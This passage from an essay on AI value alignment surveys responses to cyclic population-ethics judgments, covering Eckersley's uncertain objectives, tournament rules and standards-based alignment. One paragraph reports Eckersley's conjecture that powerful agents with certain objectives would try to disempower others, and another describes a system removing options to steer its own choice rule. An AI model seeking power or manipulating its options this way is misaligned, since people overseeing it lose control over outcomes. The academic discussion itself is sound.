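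In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective instead of adopting a complete ranking, and he works out how much uncertainty it needs. Philosophers such as Gustaf Arrhenius have proved that no complete ranking of populations satisfies certain plausible principles, because together they require a cycle. Eckersley argues that adopting a ranking anyway would be irresponsible in high-stakes uses, such as allocating scarce medical care, while people disagree so much about which principle to give up. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a utility function, since people's pairwise choices reflect the same conflicting principles.

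One way is to let the objective leave some pairs unranked, but leaving out a single pair is not enough. If the objective keeps "A+ over A" and "B over A+", transitivity puts B above A, so that pair is ranked too. At least two pairs must therefore be left unranked in a cycle of any length. In the running example, a designer could keep "B over A+", the 85% judgment, and leave A unranked against both of the others. This is less cautious than the transitive core. Broome's theory gives the same result if the neutral level is vague over a range from below 50 to above 60. Eckersley mentions Broome's theory as one that appears to meet his bounds.

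The other way is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every ranking violates at least one judgment in the cycle, so the judgments' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. In a cycle of k judgments, at least one judgment must then have a probability of violation of 1/k or more. This minimum is a third for A, A+ and B, and an eleventh for the eleven pains, where an objective could give every judgment a probability of about 91%.

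The percentages in the running example cannot serve as these probabilities, because they exceed the 200% ceiling for any mix of rankings. Subtracting five percentage points from each judgment solves this and gives:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | Judgment it violates |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A+ | 45% | A+ over A |
| B, A+, A | 35% | A over B |
| A+, A, B | 20% | B over A+ |

A system that chooses the option most likely to be best would always choose A, ignoring the judgment that A+ is better than A, just as a fixed ranking would. Eckersley suggests choosing the leading option only if it is ahead by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. If the required lead were 20 points, the system would ask for supervision, because A leads B by only 10. He also suggests choosing at random among the options that are likely enough to be best, so that the system doesn't always violate the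 same principle.

A partial order leaves some options unranked, so it gives the system less guidance. Eckersley lists several ways the system could handle these options, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option or treating them all as equally good, but he admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing favours whatever already exists, so a world at A stays there, despite the judgment that A+ is better than A. Treating the options as equal lets a small difference in cost determine the choice. Searching for something better works only if a world like C is possible.

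A series of choices between unranked options can also leave the system worse off by its own ranking. Suppose it ranks B above A+ but doesn't rank A against either. It could swap B for A, since neither is better, and then A for A+ for the same reason, ending with a world it ranks below the one it started with. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down prevents this. However, a system that started at A may still choose A+ while one that started at B may not, so the result depends on the path.

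Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will disempower only those who threaten many different goals. The idea is that someone who isn't sure what is best has more reason to tolerate people who disagree. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the second depends on what the agent is uncertain about. An agent that cannot rank A, A+ and B might still find that more power would help it bring about any of them.

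### Tournaments between options

Some philosophers accept that the right choice depends on which options are available. Elliott Thornley discusses one such theory, from Abelard Podgorski, about when it is wrong to create people. It starts from the complaints people could make about a choice. Someone with a bad life can complain about having been created, but someone who never exists cannot complain about missing a good life. Podgorski treats complaints as comparisons between two options, and a decision among several options as a tournament in which every option is compared with every other.

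A simple version of this idea, without the details of Podgorski's own rule, fits Parfit's weaker form of the paradox. Between A and A+, nobody has a complaint about either world, so they tie. Between A+ and B, the extra people could complain that they are each 30 points worse off in A+, which outweighs the 20 points each original person loses in B, so B beats A+. Between A and B, the original people can complain about B, but the extra people can't complain about A because they don't exist in it, so A beats B.

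If the rule excludes any world that loses to another, only A is left when all three are available. But when only A and A+ are available, either is acceptable. B's presence rules out A+ even though nobody chooses B, which no fixed ranking can produce. One reason for this, close to Temkin's, is that once B is possible, the extra people in A+ could have been better off.

The strict form of the running example is harder because each world loses to another, so the rule excludes all three. A tournament can either allow all three, which leaves the choice open, or use the margins of defeat. Choosing the world that loses by the smallest margin selects A and overrides the judgment "A+ over A".

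Anyone who controls the available options can steer such a rule. In the complaints version, a planner who wants A+ can make it acceptable by making B impossible. The maximal lottery has the same weakness. If A becomes impossible, the probability of B rises from 15% to 100%, so a system that can achieve B most easily has a reason to rule out A before the draw. A fixed set of scores can't be steered this way, because removing one option never changes the order of the rest.

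Defenders can reply that the verdict *should* change when an option really is impossible, since nobody can complain about missing it. The problem arises when the system itself removes the option. A designer could prevent this by applying the rule to the options that existed before the system acted, but would then have to decide which options those were. Unlike retrained scores, the lottery also stays the same when someone adds an exact copy of a world, or a world that loses to all the others.

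Thornley has other objections to complaints-based theories. One is that they face an especially acute form of *improvable-life avoidance*, in which the possibility of making someone's good life even better counts against creating her at all. He argues that Podgorski's theory has this problem too, so a designer who adopted the theory to handle the cycle would have to accept some strange verdicts in other cases.

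### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to starting from people's preferences between whole outcomes, as every proposal so far does. They argue that people construct these preferences from their reasons and values, often in response to a particular context, and that some of those values have no common scale. On this view, a preference for A over B is evidence of what someone cares about, such as quality of life, and the system should learn that concept along with the judgment. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, but they don't accept a learned reward as a general description of what someone wants.

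They also deny that a rational agent must have one consistent set of preferences over everything. A tool's preferences could be coherent within its task without a utility function covering all outcomes. They would have many systems, each following standards suited to its role, instead of one powerful system aligned with the combined preferences of humanity. The people affected would negotiate those standards.

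An assistant that advises a government on population policy, for example, might have a duty to explain the case for each of the three judgments and leave the decision to the government. It would never need to rank A, A+ and B. The main attraction of this approach is that people who disagree about the three worlds might still agree on that duty.

The people who receive the advice still face the cycle, and if they vote on the worlds two at a time, the order of the votes can decide the winner. The approach also works less well for a system that acts on a large scale without asking, because its actions help determine which world comes about whether or not it ranks the worlds. Its standards could forbid any major change that people haven't agreed to. If the world is at A, that rule would keep it there, even though 60% of people think A+ is better.
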